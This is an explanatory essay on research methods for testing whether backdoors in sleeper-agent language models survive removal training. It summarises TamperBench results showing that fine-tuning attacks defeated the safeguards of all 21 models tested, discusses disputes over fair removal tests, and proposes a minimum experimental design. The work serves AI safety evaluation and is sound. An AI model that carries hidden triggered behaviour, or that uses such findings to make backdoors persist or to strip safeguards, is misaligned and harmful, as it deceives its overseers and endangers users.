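The number of fine-tuning steps a backdoor survives is not enough by itself to show that it is persistent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards built by filtering a model's pretraining data, ranks earlier work by the most fine-tuning steps each study tested. It warns that the studies are hard to compare because their models, data, batch sizes and other settings differ. The ranking also counts every step the testers ran, even if the attack succeeded much earlier.

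### The side that tunes more tends to win

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that compared developers' claims about their safeguards with outside tests. Developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers report that the best safeguards resist several hundred.

Hossain and colleagues searched systematically for successful attacks, running 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. They counted only results that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by 10% or less. At least one attack worked well on each of the 21 models, including five with published safeguards. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74.

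They also tried tuning the safeguards. Against a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, tuning the Booster safeguard lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher for both safeguards they tried, with either default or tuned settings. Tuning can therefore make a safeguard effective against a weak attack, but it did not make these two effective against a strong one.

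Sleeper-agent experiments have sometimes favored the side inserting the backdoor and sometimes the side removing it. Boisvert and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors from their customer-service agents with only a short training run at a very low learning rate. In the Llama rebuild, the removal side could try different data, learning rates and kinds of fine-tuning against finished backdoors, but the builders could not see which removals worked and then insert a stronger backdoor.

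A simple calculation shows how much searching a strong claim needs. If a fraction f of the possible settings would remove a backdoor, and a researcher picks N of them at random, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − f)ᴺ

If one setting in ten removes the backdoor, four random trials will all miss such a setting 66% of the time, and it takes 29 trials to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one in a hundred does, the same chance takes 299 trials. A search that learns from earlier trials can be faster, but not if the backdoor rate is 100% in every trial, so backdoor strength would be a better measure to guide the search.

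### What counts as a fair test

On AXRP, Hubinger said that the 2024 team's backdoors were very robust "in at least some circumstances", especially in the largest models with the most reasoning. The team did not claim that the backdoors would survive all training. It tried adversarial training because it had originally wanted the paper to include a way of removing the behaviour.

The replicators want a stricter test because they use sleeper agents to judge new safety methods. If almost any training would remove a backdoor, removing it with a sophisticated method is not evidence that the method is good. They therefore recommend first trying simple, untargeted training, such as pirate training, and trying learning rates about ten times higher than standard.

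Critics doubt that such training is good evidence about real safety training. A commenter on the Llama rebuild thought the important sequence was to take a model without harmlessness training, insert a harmful backdoor, and then apply harmlessness training. That sequence does not involve pirate speech. The replicators concede that their choice of methods is arbitrary and a bit strange, since developers rarely fine-tune a model on another model's answers, which often damages its abilities. They respond that they measure this damage, and that a backdoor was not robust if it can be removed without much damage.

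The critics are right that pirate training can't show what ordinary safety training would do to a sleeper agent. The stricter test is still fair for a model meant to test new methods, because a backdoor that simple training removes is useless for that purpose. A high learning rate is also legitimate if the model stays useful, so the limit on lost ability is an important part of the test.

Xu, Westover and colleagues study when training on some prompts changes a model's behaviour on others. They at first required trained models to keep more than 90% of their original performance on MMLU. After an online critic questioned this limit, they extended it to Olympiad problems and FollowBench. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers, then looked stronger, but their other main conclusions stayed the same.

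### A minimum design

The evidence so far suggests a minimum design that would take about 32 removal runs for each backdoor:

| Part of the test | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Copies of the sleeper agent | Five, with a different random seed for each insertion |
| Removal data | HHH answers and one untargeted alternative, such as pirate answers |
| Weights | A LoRA adapter and full fine-tuning |
| Learning rates | The standard rate for each kind of fine-tuning, then 3 and 10 times that rate |
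| Steps | At least ten times as many at the standard rate as at the highest rate |
| Capability limit | At most a 10% loss on each of several benchmarks, fixed in advance |
| Test for return | More of the same training, then training on ordinary answers |

Two kinds of data, two kinds of fine-tuning and three learning rates give 12 combinations. The researchers would first try all 12 on one copy of the sleeper agent. They would then repeat the three most effective combinations on the other four copies, which takes 12 more runs, in case one of them succeeded by luck. They would also need to repeat the two combinations that use HHH data at the standard learning rate, one with an adapter and one with full fine-tuning, on those four copies, which takes another eight runs. These eight runs test whether the backdoor survives standard training, while the wider search tests whether any of the 12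 combinations removes it.

Even this design supports only limited claims. If a backdoor survives one combination of settings in all five copies, the true removal rate for that combination could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. And if one in ten of all possible combinations removes the backdoor, a random sample of twelve would include none of them about 28% of the time.

The capability limit needs several benchmarks because a single one can miss damage to other abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that when attacks lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, each of four other benchmarks also fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases. But this does not show that other abilities are intact whenever MMLU-Pro scores do not fall.

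The researchers should measure the backdoor rate and the benchmarks on the same checkpoints. When they test whether the backdoor returns, the ordinary answers should include neither the trigger nor the bad response. If a pirate-trained model's backdoor comes back along with its normal speech, the removal would count as a failure.
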